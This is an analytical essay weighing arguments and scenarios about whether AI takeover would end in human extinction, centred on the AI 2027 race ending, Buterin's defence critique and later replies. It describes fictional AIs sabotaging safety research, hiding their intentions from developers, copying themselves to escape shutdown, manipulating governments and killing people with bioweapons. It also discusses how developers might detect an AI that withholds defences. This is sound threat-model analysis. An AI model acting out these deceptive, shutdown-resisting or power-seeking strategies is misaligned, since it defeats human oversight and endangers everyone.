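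His argument still requires the AI systems to have some way of gaining power. He lists possibilities such as hacking, money, automated factories, social influence and widespread destruction. These are only illustrations, and he expects real events to involve things we are badly placed to foresee. He also uses them to show how an attempt could fail, since factories are hard to hide and experiments take time. He thinks it more likely than not that people would stop the AI systems before they fully disempowered humanity, even after a trillion dollars of damage.

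Carlsmith lists extinction as only one possible route to disempowerment. An AI could also gain much of its power peacefully, by selling things that people want. It might keep seeking power even if its developers had successfully trained it not to harm people directly. Someone who accepts his whole argument could therefore consistently think that extinction is unlikely.

### Extinction as a side effect

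An AI in control might cause extinction without choosing a method of killing. Its factories, mines and solar panels would take up land, including farmland, and people would starve if they lost enough farmland. Its industry would also produce heat, whose effect is fairly simple to calculate.

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, worked out how much this would warm a planet whose inhabitants kept using more energy. They were writing about technological civilisations in general, including alien ones, but their formula applies equally to an economy run by machines:

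ΔT / T = (1 + (4 / (1 − A)) × (Q / S))^(1/4) − 1

Here T is the planet's temperature without the extra heat, about 288 kelvin (15°C) for the Earth, and ΔT is the warming. A is the share of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3. S is the strength of the sunlight, 1,360 watts per square metre. Q is the waste heat, now about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.

Suppose a machine economy used 1,000 times as much energy as people use today.

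1. Q would be 40 watts per square metre.
2. (4 / 0.7) × (40 / 1,360) is about 0.168.
3. The fourth root of 1.168 is about 1.04, so the temperature would rise by 4%.
4. 4% of 288 kelvin is a warming of about 11°C.

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a warming of 12°C could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for placental mammals, including humans. A thousandfold increase in energy use takes ten doublings, and two more would bring the warming to about 40°C, close to the point at which they think a planet like ours could lose much of its water. Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the industrial revolution. At that rate ten doublings would take about 350 years, but a machine economy that doubled every year would take ten years.

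Like the deliberate heating that RAND studied, waste heat would reach people in remote places, even if the AI had no aims concerning them. But the claim that waste heat would cause extinction is still a physical one that could be false, because it depends on how much industry the AI builds, where, and what powers it.

Solar panels add less heat than nuclear reactors that supply the same power, because much of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway. According to Balbi and Lingam's formula for solar power, even panels that reflected nothing would have to cover about 39% of the Earth's surface, which is more than all its land, to add the same 40 watts per square metre. An AI that relied on ground-based solar panels would therefore take people's farms long before the heat became dangerous.

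The AI must also build an enormous industry on Earth. If it moved into space early, or if its goals needed only modest energy, the heat would never build up. The formula is rough because it gives the whole planet one temperature and leaves out further changes to the atmosphere, which Balbi and Lingam expect would make the warming worse. Warming of 11°C wouldn't kill everyone, because some people could move towards the poles or live in cooled buildings. For extinction to follow, the industry must keep growing and the AI must not keep anyone alive in a shelter.

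In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares describes a version in which the Earth freezes because an AI has surrounded the sun with machinery to collect its light. He points out that living things also contain energy, and that an AI that didn't care about them could take their energy as well as the sun's. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that climate damage from rapid industrial growth was a more plausible and more important danger than the loss of sunlight.

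### Whether an AI in control would spare people

Soares gives other reasons why an AI that was indifferent to people would kill them. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, and he thinks killing them would be much easier than watching them all. He also argues that people would make poor trading partners, because a capable enough AI could rearrange their atoms into better partners. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and says the remaining horses survive because some people like having them around.

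The comparison also supports his critics, since the affection of some humans was enough to keep horses from dying out. Christiano thinks the answer depends on whether an AI would care about people even slightly, because sparing them would take so few of its resources. He guesses that killing everyone could increase an AI's resources by only a billionth or a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth livable would delay its growth by about a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He says most human societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of goals, such as protecting the environment or treating fictional characters well.

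Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at around 50%. He thinks the most likely cause is a war between powerful AI systems, in which one of them takes resources from humans or grows as fast as it can in order to win. Weak AI systems might also kill many people during a takeover, and some AI systems might have goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He thinks an AI might also kill people for their resources out of pure indifference, but considers this less likely than the other causes.

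Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives more detailed estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. All of them assume that misaligned AI systems have taken over:

| Cause of death | Deaths short of extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share of people die (including the cases of extinction) | 15% |
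| An AI that actively wants people dead, or wants to change them beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | About 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| All causes together | About 50% of people die on average (including the cases of extinction) | 25% |

The method of killing matters most during the takeover itself, but the takeover contributes only a small part of Greenblatt's 25%. He thinks a takeover could kill most people or almost nobody, depending on how many people the AI needs to kill to win.

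Greenblatt agrees with Soares that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing everyone. But he thinks an AI is about 85% likely to have at least a small reason to spare us, and that a small reason would be enough about 80% of the time, which gives about a 70% chance that a small reason would prevent deaths from industrial growth. The AI might care a little because of its training, or aliens it met later might reward it for having kept us alive. A more exotic possibility is *acausal trade*, in which parties that never meet still cooperate because each can predict what the other would do.

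A small motive to keep people alive wouldn't be enough if the AI was unwilling to delay its growth by a month, or if it never got round to helping, as people often neglect tiny priorities. Survival might also be bleak. Greenblatt notes that an AI with only a slight concern for people might still boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter.

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes found the reasoning sensible but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. The commenter imagined an AI that counts each person it kills as a loss of one unit and each star it can use as a gain of about 1,000. For this AI, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars, so it would readily slow down to avoid killing them. But the commenter thought that training that went wrong enough to allow a takeover would almost never produce such a convenient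 preference. If so, Greenblatt's reasoning implies that most takeovers would end in extinction.

Soares replied to Christiano that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something like humans. He expects that such an AI would replace us with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing us. This is a good objection, because an AI that wants beings like us to exist may not want to keep the humans who already do. It also weakens the comparison with horses, since people have changed most domestic animals to suit themselves.

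Christiano's figures make a strong case that sparing people would take few resources, but they are much weaker evidence about whether an AI would want to. Nobody has observed how a superintelligence acts on its weakest preferences. Soares acknowledged that he hadn't thought about this much, and that his post dealt only with an AI that didn't care at all. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt gave figures that imply a one-in-three chance of extinction, then edited the comment to say that extinction was notably less likely than that.

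These estimates are too unstable to treat extinction as settled once AI systems control humanity. Carlsmith's original figures give a 5.4% chance that AI systems disempower humanity by 2070. If a quarter of those cases ended in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, the chance of extinction by this route would be about 1.4%, but it would stay close to 5.4% if nearly all of them did. Carlsmith and Greenblatt define the loss of control slightly differently, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that the risk of extinction depends heavily on what the AI does after taking control.

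Greenblatt doesn't think the answer should change anyone's actions much, since a takeover would be terrible even if most people lived. One commenter under Soares's post thought it mattered because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter thought that telling them everyone will almost certainly die would therefore mislead them if it wasn't true.

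### How a weak motive brings the method back

If an AI has to kill people to take control, it has a strong reason to do so, and the main question about a method is whether it would work. Once the AI has control, it would gain very little from killing people, so even a method that would work might not be worth the effort.

Soares worries that people might build a rival superintelligence, which the AI could prevent by killing everyone or by guarding them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that guarding people would use five units of resources, where one unit is a trillionth of all the resources the AI could ever have. Suppose also that the AI cares slightly about people and would give up two units to keep them alive.

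1. If a method of killing everyone costs one unit, killing costs the AI three units in total, counting the two it loses because it cares. That is less than five, so it kills them.
2. If survivors are hard to find and the method costs four units, killing costs six in total. The AI guards people instead.
3. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, even the expensive method costs only four, and it kills them.

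The difficulty of reaching people in remote places seemed fairly unimportant for an AI in control, because such an AI has plenty of time. But the difficulty matters again if the AI has only a weak motive to kill everyone, because it might decide that reaching them isn't worth the effort. Whether humanity goes extinct could then depend on whether the AI has a method that reaches everyone at once with little effort, even though it could easily carry out a more demanding one.

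The resources needed to guard people matter just as much. Soares assumes that guarding would take a lot, but another commenter under his post replied that an AI society could keep several superintelligent police officers for every human with far less than a trillionth of its resources. If guarding took half a unit, it would use less than either method in the example, and even an AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to kill them to avoid guarding them. A superintelligence would presumably find ways to guard or kill people with fewer resources, and there is little basis for saying which would end up taking less.

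If people would die as a side effect of the AI's industry destroying their habitat, letting them die takes no resources, but saving them does. Greenblatt thinks preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people alive in some other form would take less, perhaps only a trillionth if the AI scanned their brains and ran them as computer programs. Suppose preserving the Earth took a billionth, and the AI would spend only a tenth of that to keep people alive. It would let the Earth become uninhabitable, but it might build a shelter if that took few enough resources. Whether anyone survived would then depend partly on engineering, such as how much energy and material it takes to keep a few thousand people cool and fed.

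Competition could greatly increase what an AI gives up by sparing people. A single AI in control might lose almost nothing by waiting a month, because the resources would still be there. If several AI systems were racing to claim them, one that waited a month could lose a large share to its rivals, and even a fairly strong concern for people might not be enough to make it wait. In Karnofsky's scenario, hundreds of millions of AI systems cooperate until they have beaten humanity, but they might not go on cooperating afterwards.

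## The last step of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, the leading AI systems of the United States and China make a deal instead of fighting. Together they gain control of the world, and later they kill everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published the scenario in April 2025.

AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how a situation might develop, and on comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings. Humans die in the "race" ending, which the team wrote first, following what seemed most plausible to them, and stay in control in the "slowdown" ending. At publication, the team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

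### Control first, killing later

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In 2027 its system Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, develops goals of its own. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work. But a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

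By December 2027, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. "AI 2027" describes this as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Agent-5 could perhaps launch a coup at this point, but it holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug". A note explains that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. It would lose very little by colonising space a few years later. A failed coup might let people stop it permanently, since they still have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities.

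Agent-5 gains the rest of its power slowly and mostly by following the rules. In 2028 the American and Chinese AI systems each convince their own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories, and by the end of the year these zones make a million robots a month. In 2029 the two AI systems propose a peace agreement under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 serves the two misaligned systems that designed it, although people believe it will serve everyone. By now everyone knows that humans would lose if the AI turned on them, and they become more trusting with every week that it doesn't.

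By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 has captured governments and the media, so it easily gets permission to expand into populated areas. After about three months, it decides that the remaining humans are too much of an obstacle. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons that infect almost everyone unnoticed and later kill most people within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival".

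The killing comes about two and a half years after people's last plausible chance to stay in control. AI 2027 calls its chapter on 2030 "Takeover", but if takeover means gaining control, it has already happened by then. If the biological weapons failed, Consensus-1 could try something else, because it would still have its robots, its drones and the cooperation of every major government. It might not need a weapon, since the robot economy is growing too fast to avoid pollution and could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect.

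The biological attack is illustrative, because replacing it with another workable method would hardly change the ending. AI 2027 already needs a second method, drones, to kill the isolated people the attack doesn't reach. Drones that can hunt down people in bunkers could presumably kill people in cities too, though less suddenly.

The ending relies much more on premise 5, that the AI has reason to kill people, which AI 2027 covers in half a sentence about humans being an impediment. One of its notes says that if the Earth were special to Agent-4, it could preserve the planet and take material from Mercury and the asteroids instead, which suggests that the AI could manage without the land people live on. In the scenario, then, people die because they are slightly in the way and the AI doesn't care enough to work around them.

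### How the authors hedge

AI 2027 calls its story "one of many possible futures" and compares the task of writing it to predicting how a third world war would go. It says the forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026, because until then it could mostly extend existing trends. Progress during 2027, it says, could plausibly be about five times faster or slower than in the story. Just before the two endings split, it adds that the story now relies on guesses about the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, and compares this to predicting the chess moves of a much better player.

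Yudkowsky and Soares use the same comparison to explain why nobody needs to predict the moves. *AI 2027* says that much of the project's value would have been lost if it had simply claimed that the AI was intelligent enough to find a way to win, and that being concrete gave the writers a better sense of the strategic situation. But it also says that they aren't particularly attached to this version of events, and it invites readers to write their own. A reader who accepts this should treat everything after October 2027, including the biological attack, as an example.

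These general hedges apply equally to every event, so they don't help readers work out which events could fail to happen without changing the ending. AI 2027 is more specific in four boxes in the race ending, which cover how Agent-4 comes to understand its own workings, how Agent-5 persuades people, how rival AI systems could make a binding agreement, and how quickly a robot economy could grow.

The box on persuasion shows how to make a step easier to accept. AI 2027 is unsure whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything, so its plot doesn't rely on that ability. Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics, only much better than people do. According to the box, the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. A reader who doubts that superhuman persuasion is possible can therefore accept the rest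 of the plot.

In its box on robots, AI 2027 compares its assumptions with things that already exist. The world economy doubles about every 20 years. A car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and some plants and insects can double their numbers in weeks. In the scenario, economic growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 32, over a few years. This would cut the doubling time from 20 years to between seven and eight months.

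The race ending doesn't defend the biological attack in this way. Earlier in the story, a newspaper reports that Agent-4 did extremely well on tests of its ability to develop biological weapons, so readers have some reason to think it could design such a weapon. But AI 2027 doesn't discuss whether the attack could go unnoticed, what defences people might have by 2030, or what Consensus-1 would do if the attack failed.

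Only one note in AI 2027's race ending is about the killing, and it follows the sentence about brain scans: "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." The note reads like a joke, but it bears on whether the ending counts as extinction. If a stored scan that could be revived counts as a living person, humanity is disempowered but not extinct. The main text suggests that the scans don't count as living people, because it describes them and the genomes as the "sole surviving artifacts of an earlier era". The scenario's one hedge about the killing is therefore about whether the victims are really dead, not whether the attack would work.

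In another note, AI 2027 says that Agent-4's goals are uncertain and that it is "quite plausible" that Agent-4 would care to some extent about the well-being, rights and preferences of humans. Even a little concern might be enough for an AI in control to spare people. The story could then stay the same until 2030 but end with humans alive and powerless. This possibility is a bigger problem for the extinction ending than doubts about the biological weapons, because Consensus-1 could kill people another way.

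### Buterin's case for defence

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised the last step in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He sets aside the questions of when superhuman AI will arrive and whether it will be dangerous by default, and objects that the leading AI in the story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly as they are now. Yet the scenario's infographic shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

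Buterin estimates how much such defences could slow an airborne disease. A disease keeps spreading only if the average number of people each infected person infects is above one. He suggests that better air could divide this number by 4, quickly telling people that they are infected could divide it by 3, and a simple boost to the immune system could divide it by 1.5. If these effects multiply, a disease that would otherwise spread from each infected person to 15 others would spread to about 0.8 on average, and would die out.

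1. Together, the defences reduce the spread by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5, or 18.
2. Each infected person now infects 15/18 of a person on average, or about 0.83.
3. After ten rounds of infection, the number of new cases per round has fallen to 0.83^10, or about 16%, of what it was.

Buterin thinks this would be enough to stop every airborne disease that exists today, even measles. The weapons in *AI 2027* are harder to stop because they spread without anyone noticing. If people don't know they are infected, the factor of 3 disappears and each infects 2.5 others, so the disease keeps spreading. Buterin's case therefore depends heavily on detection. He proposes constant monitoring for unfamiliar viruses, and doubts that a disease could reach the whole world undetected if there were enough of it.

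He still thinks a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous and hard for people to win. He admits that his arguments about disease don't cover the scenario's tiny armed drones, though he thinks drones couldn't produce such a sudden and complete victory. More modestly, he hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an already powerful AI from attacking.

To see how deterrence might work, suppose with invented numbers that killing everyone would give Consensus-1 1% more of what it wants, while a failed attack would cost it 50%. If *q* is the chance of failure, the attack is worth trying only if

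0.01 × (1 − *q*) > 0.5 × *q*

This is true only when *q* is below about 2%. An AI that stands to lose far more than it could gain would need a nearly perfect method. The note about Agent-5 in AI 2027 supports Buterin here, because an AI that gives up a coup to be safe should also worry about a small chance that its attack will fail.

But a patient AI could also wait until failure would do it little harm. By 2030 in the story, people have very little power left to punish a failed attack. If Consensus-1 would lose only 0.1% by failing, the attack would be worth trying unless its chance of failing was above about 91%.

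Buterin says his defences also depend on three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. Finally, it must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He thinks people could meet the second condition because software developers could use powerful AI to find their own bugs before attackers did. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as AI 2027 imagines. For the third condition, he wants people to have their own AI systems that warn them when something they read is trying to manipulate them, though it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and a few other decision-makers to have these.

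In *AI 2027*, the first and third conditions have clearly failed by 2030, since Consensus-1 has taken over Agent-5's role in the armed forces and captured governments and the media. Buterin presents his essay as a criticism of the killing, but his defences work only if the AI has much less control when it attacks. His argument is therefore mostly about premise 4, that the AI succeeds in taking control. He nearly says this when he calls the leading AI's ability to eliminate everyone else a "knob" that people can adjust.

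### What the replies rely on

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it point by point. In the comments, Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argued that whichever mechanism a misaligned superintelligence chose would probably be better than any specific plan people could come up with. Another commenter said that AI 2027 used a disease because it was easy to imagine, and that predicting the real method would require thinking like a superintelligence.

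This reply relies on the general form of premise 6, that some method would work. It is a reasonable answer to someone who has found a flaw in one disease. But Buterin expects AI to improve defences as well as attacks, so even if a superintelligence would find a better method, that method might not beat the better defences.

Demski also replied that, in the story, any new defences would come from AI, and the best AI systems are all on the same side. These systems could fail to develop any defence that threatened their plans, or develop a bad version of it. Buterin's scenario would require power to be spread among many more independent AI systems. Demski wasn't sure that even hundreds of leading companies would be enough, since they would all train their systems with similar methods and similar data.

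His second argument is better because it doesn't rely on a method that nobody can imagine. But the extinction conclusion then depends on all the best AI systems being misaligned, a stronger claim than premise 2, which is about a single system. The argument also assumes that these systems already control the development of new technology, which is part of premise 4.

Kokotajlo made a concession about the method, then relied on the same two premises. His gut feeling was that real events would be much less "clean" than the ending of *AI 2027*, and he could imagine "something more like a messy war". He attributed the cleaner ending to pressure to keep the scenario simple and the word count low. He also agreed that people could foil any particular strategy, including biological weapons, if a rival company with an aligned superintelligence prepared the right countermeasures quickly enough.

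Someone who thinks the method is only an example should respond this way. But the response fits poorly with AI 2027's stated goal of "predictive accuracy", since it means the scenario uses this attack partly because it was quick to describe. The concession also weakens the case for extinction more than the case for takeover. A messy war could end with many people alive under AI control, whereas an attack that kills almost everyone within hours could not. Kokotajlo concluded that the situation would be "pretty grim for humanity", which is compatible with either result.

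Kokotajlo's main argument was that nobody would have an aligned AI to build the defences. In the race ending, people never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so they can't have the trustworthy advisers that Buterin wants. DeepCent's AI might be capable enough to expose Agent-5's lies, but it is misaligned too. Kokotajlo imagined that the leading companies had bought, joined or crushed their competitors during 2028, although this isn't in the race ending. His argument mostly answers Buterin's complaint of inconsistency. The AI systems making the medical discoveries would decide which ones people got, so medicine could advance enormously while defences lagged behind.

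Even good defences might not be enough. Kokotajlo gave the example of France protecting its power grid and computer networks against superintelligent hackers. France would survive the initial attack, but it would then face a huge force of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. In his view, the AI would by then be "the superior player" and also have "the better hand of cards". The chess games in which a weaker player beat an engine that had no queen are little reassurance here, because the AI would have both more skill and more resources.

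Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought governments might reduce this danger by using AI from different companies in different military units. But he worried that the systems could all be misaligned and work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

They also disagreed about how long a lag would be too much for an aligned rival. Kokotajlo thought six months probably would be. AI 2027 estimates that Agent-5's copies think about 200 times faster than people, so they do about 100 years of thinking in that time. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected that making an AI aligned would delay a company by more than that.

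The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month lag seemed fine, because building large-scale physical infrastructure takes years. A century of extra thinking could be decisive in hacking or military strategy, but it wouldn't let the leading AI finish its factories right away. A rival six months behind might still have time to install air filters. Davidson's point is much less helpful if the leader can use those six months to sabotage the rival, which Kokotajlo also feared.

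### Whether withholding defences would expose the AI

Davidson also questioned whether an AI could withhold defences without people noticing. If it failed to come up with an idea it should have had, its developers might realise it was holding back. They could then train it to stop, and might remove its misalignment in the process.

He described how OpenBrain could check for this. The company would ask its early system Agent-1 for the 50 most promising ways to improve defences, and human experts would separately make their own list. If the experts had a great idea that Agent-1 had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment.

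Kokotajlo thought the AI could easily avoid suspicion while running lots of impressive defence projects and neglecting the few that would stop a takeover. He compared it to OpenAI, arguing that if the company's leaders really wanted to prevent a dangerous concentration of power, they would develop better ways of governing OpenAI and lobby to make these compulsory for everyone. In his view, they don't, but few people treat this as proof of bad intentions because there is no strong consensus that the leaders should do these things.

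Finnveden didn't think the comparison was quite right. A few non-profits can't do much to change OpenAI's behaviour, but the US government and most of civil society together could. He thought OpenBrain's employees had that kind of power over their AI. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted Agent-5. He had been imagining that its leaders trusted the system and only a few junior employees were suspicious. Davidson thought a company was unlikely to make the effort his test required and wasn't sure how much it would help.

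The test should work best early, when human experts can still think of things the AI should have thought of. By 2028 Agent-5 could probably give a convincing reason for rejecting any idea on the experts' list. Davidson's objection therefore gives little reason to think the 2030 attack would fail, but good reason to doubt that the AI would get that far, because it would have to hide its intentions for years, starting when people could still switch it off. Like Buterin's defences, the objection makes premise 4 less certain and does not depend on how the AI would kill people.

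Yudkowsky, who hadn't yet read Buterin's essay, doubted that people would build defences in time even if no AI interfered. He asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of delusions caused by chatbots, and pointed out that Covid hadn't led to massive investment in fast defences. These examples are good reason to expect institutions to act slowly, but Buterin's claim is about a world with vastly more capable AI to do the work. Buterin also describes many of his proposals as what people should do, without predicting that they will.

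Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree about the ending, but both think that longer timelines would help defenders and that it is dangerous to assume that building one dominant, aligned AI is the only way forward. They also disagree about how much making the world harder to attack would protect people. Kokotajlo points out that we deal with murder by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. He thinks it may be acceptable for weaker AI systems to be misaligned, but not for the most powerful ones.

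### When an aligned rival exists

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario in which misaligned AI systems fail to take over. Kokotajlo's own organisation, AI Futures Project, later published a scenario that describes such a failure, Steven's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Its two main changes to *AI 2027* are that OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind it, and that Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. The scenario also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent.

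One of the competitors, Elaris Labs, builds an aligned system called Elara-3. The US government shuts down Agent-4, but by then Chinese hackers have stolen a copy, and that copy has allied with DeepCent's system, later called Deep-2. Before DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 too, Agent-4 secretly sends itself to other computers around the world. It then offers help to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. By late November 2027, the two misaligned systems control many conventional weapons and have started preparing biological ones.

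Two misaligned systems, Deep-2 and Agent-4, put their chance of taking over at only 10%, and much of that depends on getting humans to fight each other. If they wait, Elara-3 will overtake them because it has far more computing power. They try to provoke a world war and fail, then offer Elara-3 a deal. Deep-2 will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 and Agent-4 leave the Earth alone.

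| | *AI 2027*, race ending | The 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's competitors | 3 to 9 months behind | Two American companies one month behind |
| Leading aligned AI | None | Elara-3 |
| Position of the misaligned AI before the end | Could easily overpower humanity | 10% chance of taking over |
| Biological weapons | Kill most people | Used only as a threat |
| What happens to people | They all die | They survive with a quarter of space |

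If the two misaligned systems cared only about their combined share of space, a 10% chance of getting everything would give them an average share of 10%. The deal offers them 75%. If the deal had only a 50% chance of holding, their average share would still be 37.5%, so they would need more than a 37.5% chance of taking over to prefer fighting.

Misaligned AI systems have biological weapons in both stories, but people die in only one of them. This fits Kokotajlo's view that whether there is an aligned rival matters more than the method of killing. But the method matters more in the 2026 scenario than in *AI 2027*. Consensus-1 could kill everyone without its biological weapons, whereas Agent-4 and Deep-2 haven't yet gained control and have to use whatever weapons they have. A weapon that could defeat every defence would greatly improve their chances and might make them refuse a deal. Steven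 thinks that with more time they would have concentrated on whichever areas favoured attack over defence, and would eventually have taken over.

The two scenarios come from the same organisation, so their agreement is weak evidence about what would happen. Steven writes that he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and that he chose a future in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model than a world war. Kokotajlo found the story a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things happen quite often in the team's exercises. He also accepted the story's criticism of the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down.

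Commenters on Buterin's essay had already argued about whether people could make such a deal. Davidson thought a misaligned AI might side with humans and expose the others. Another commenter suggested offering it 80% of the reachable universe, more than it would get by splitting everything with several rivals. Thane Ruthenis replied that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that it was keeping its word, so it would betray them as soon as it no longer needed them. In the 2026 scenario, people overcome this problem only because Elara-3 negotiates for them and helps design the system that enforces the deal.
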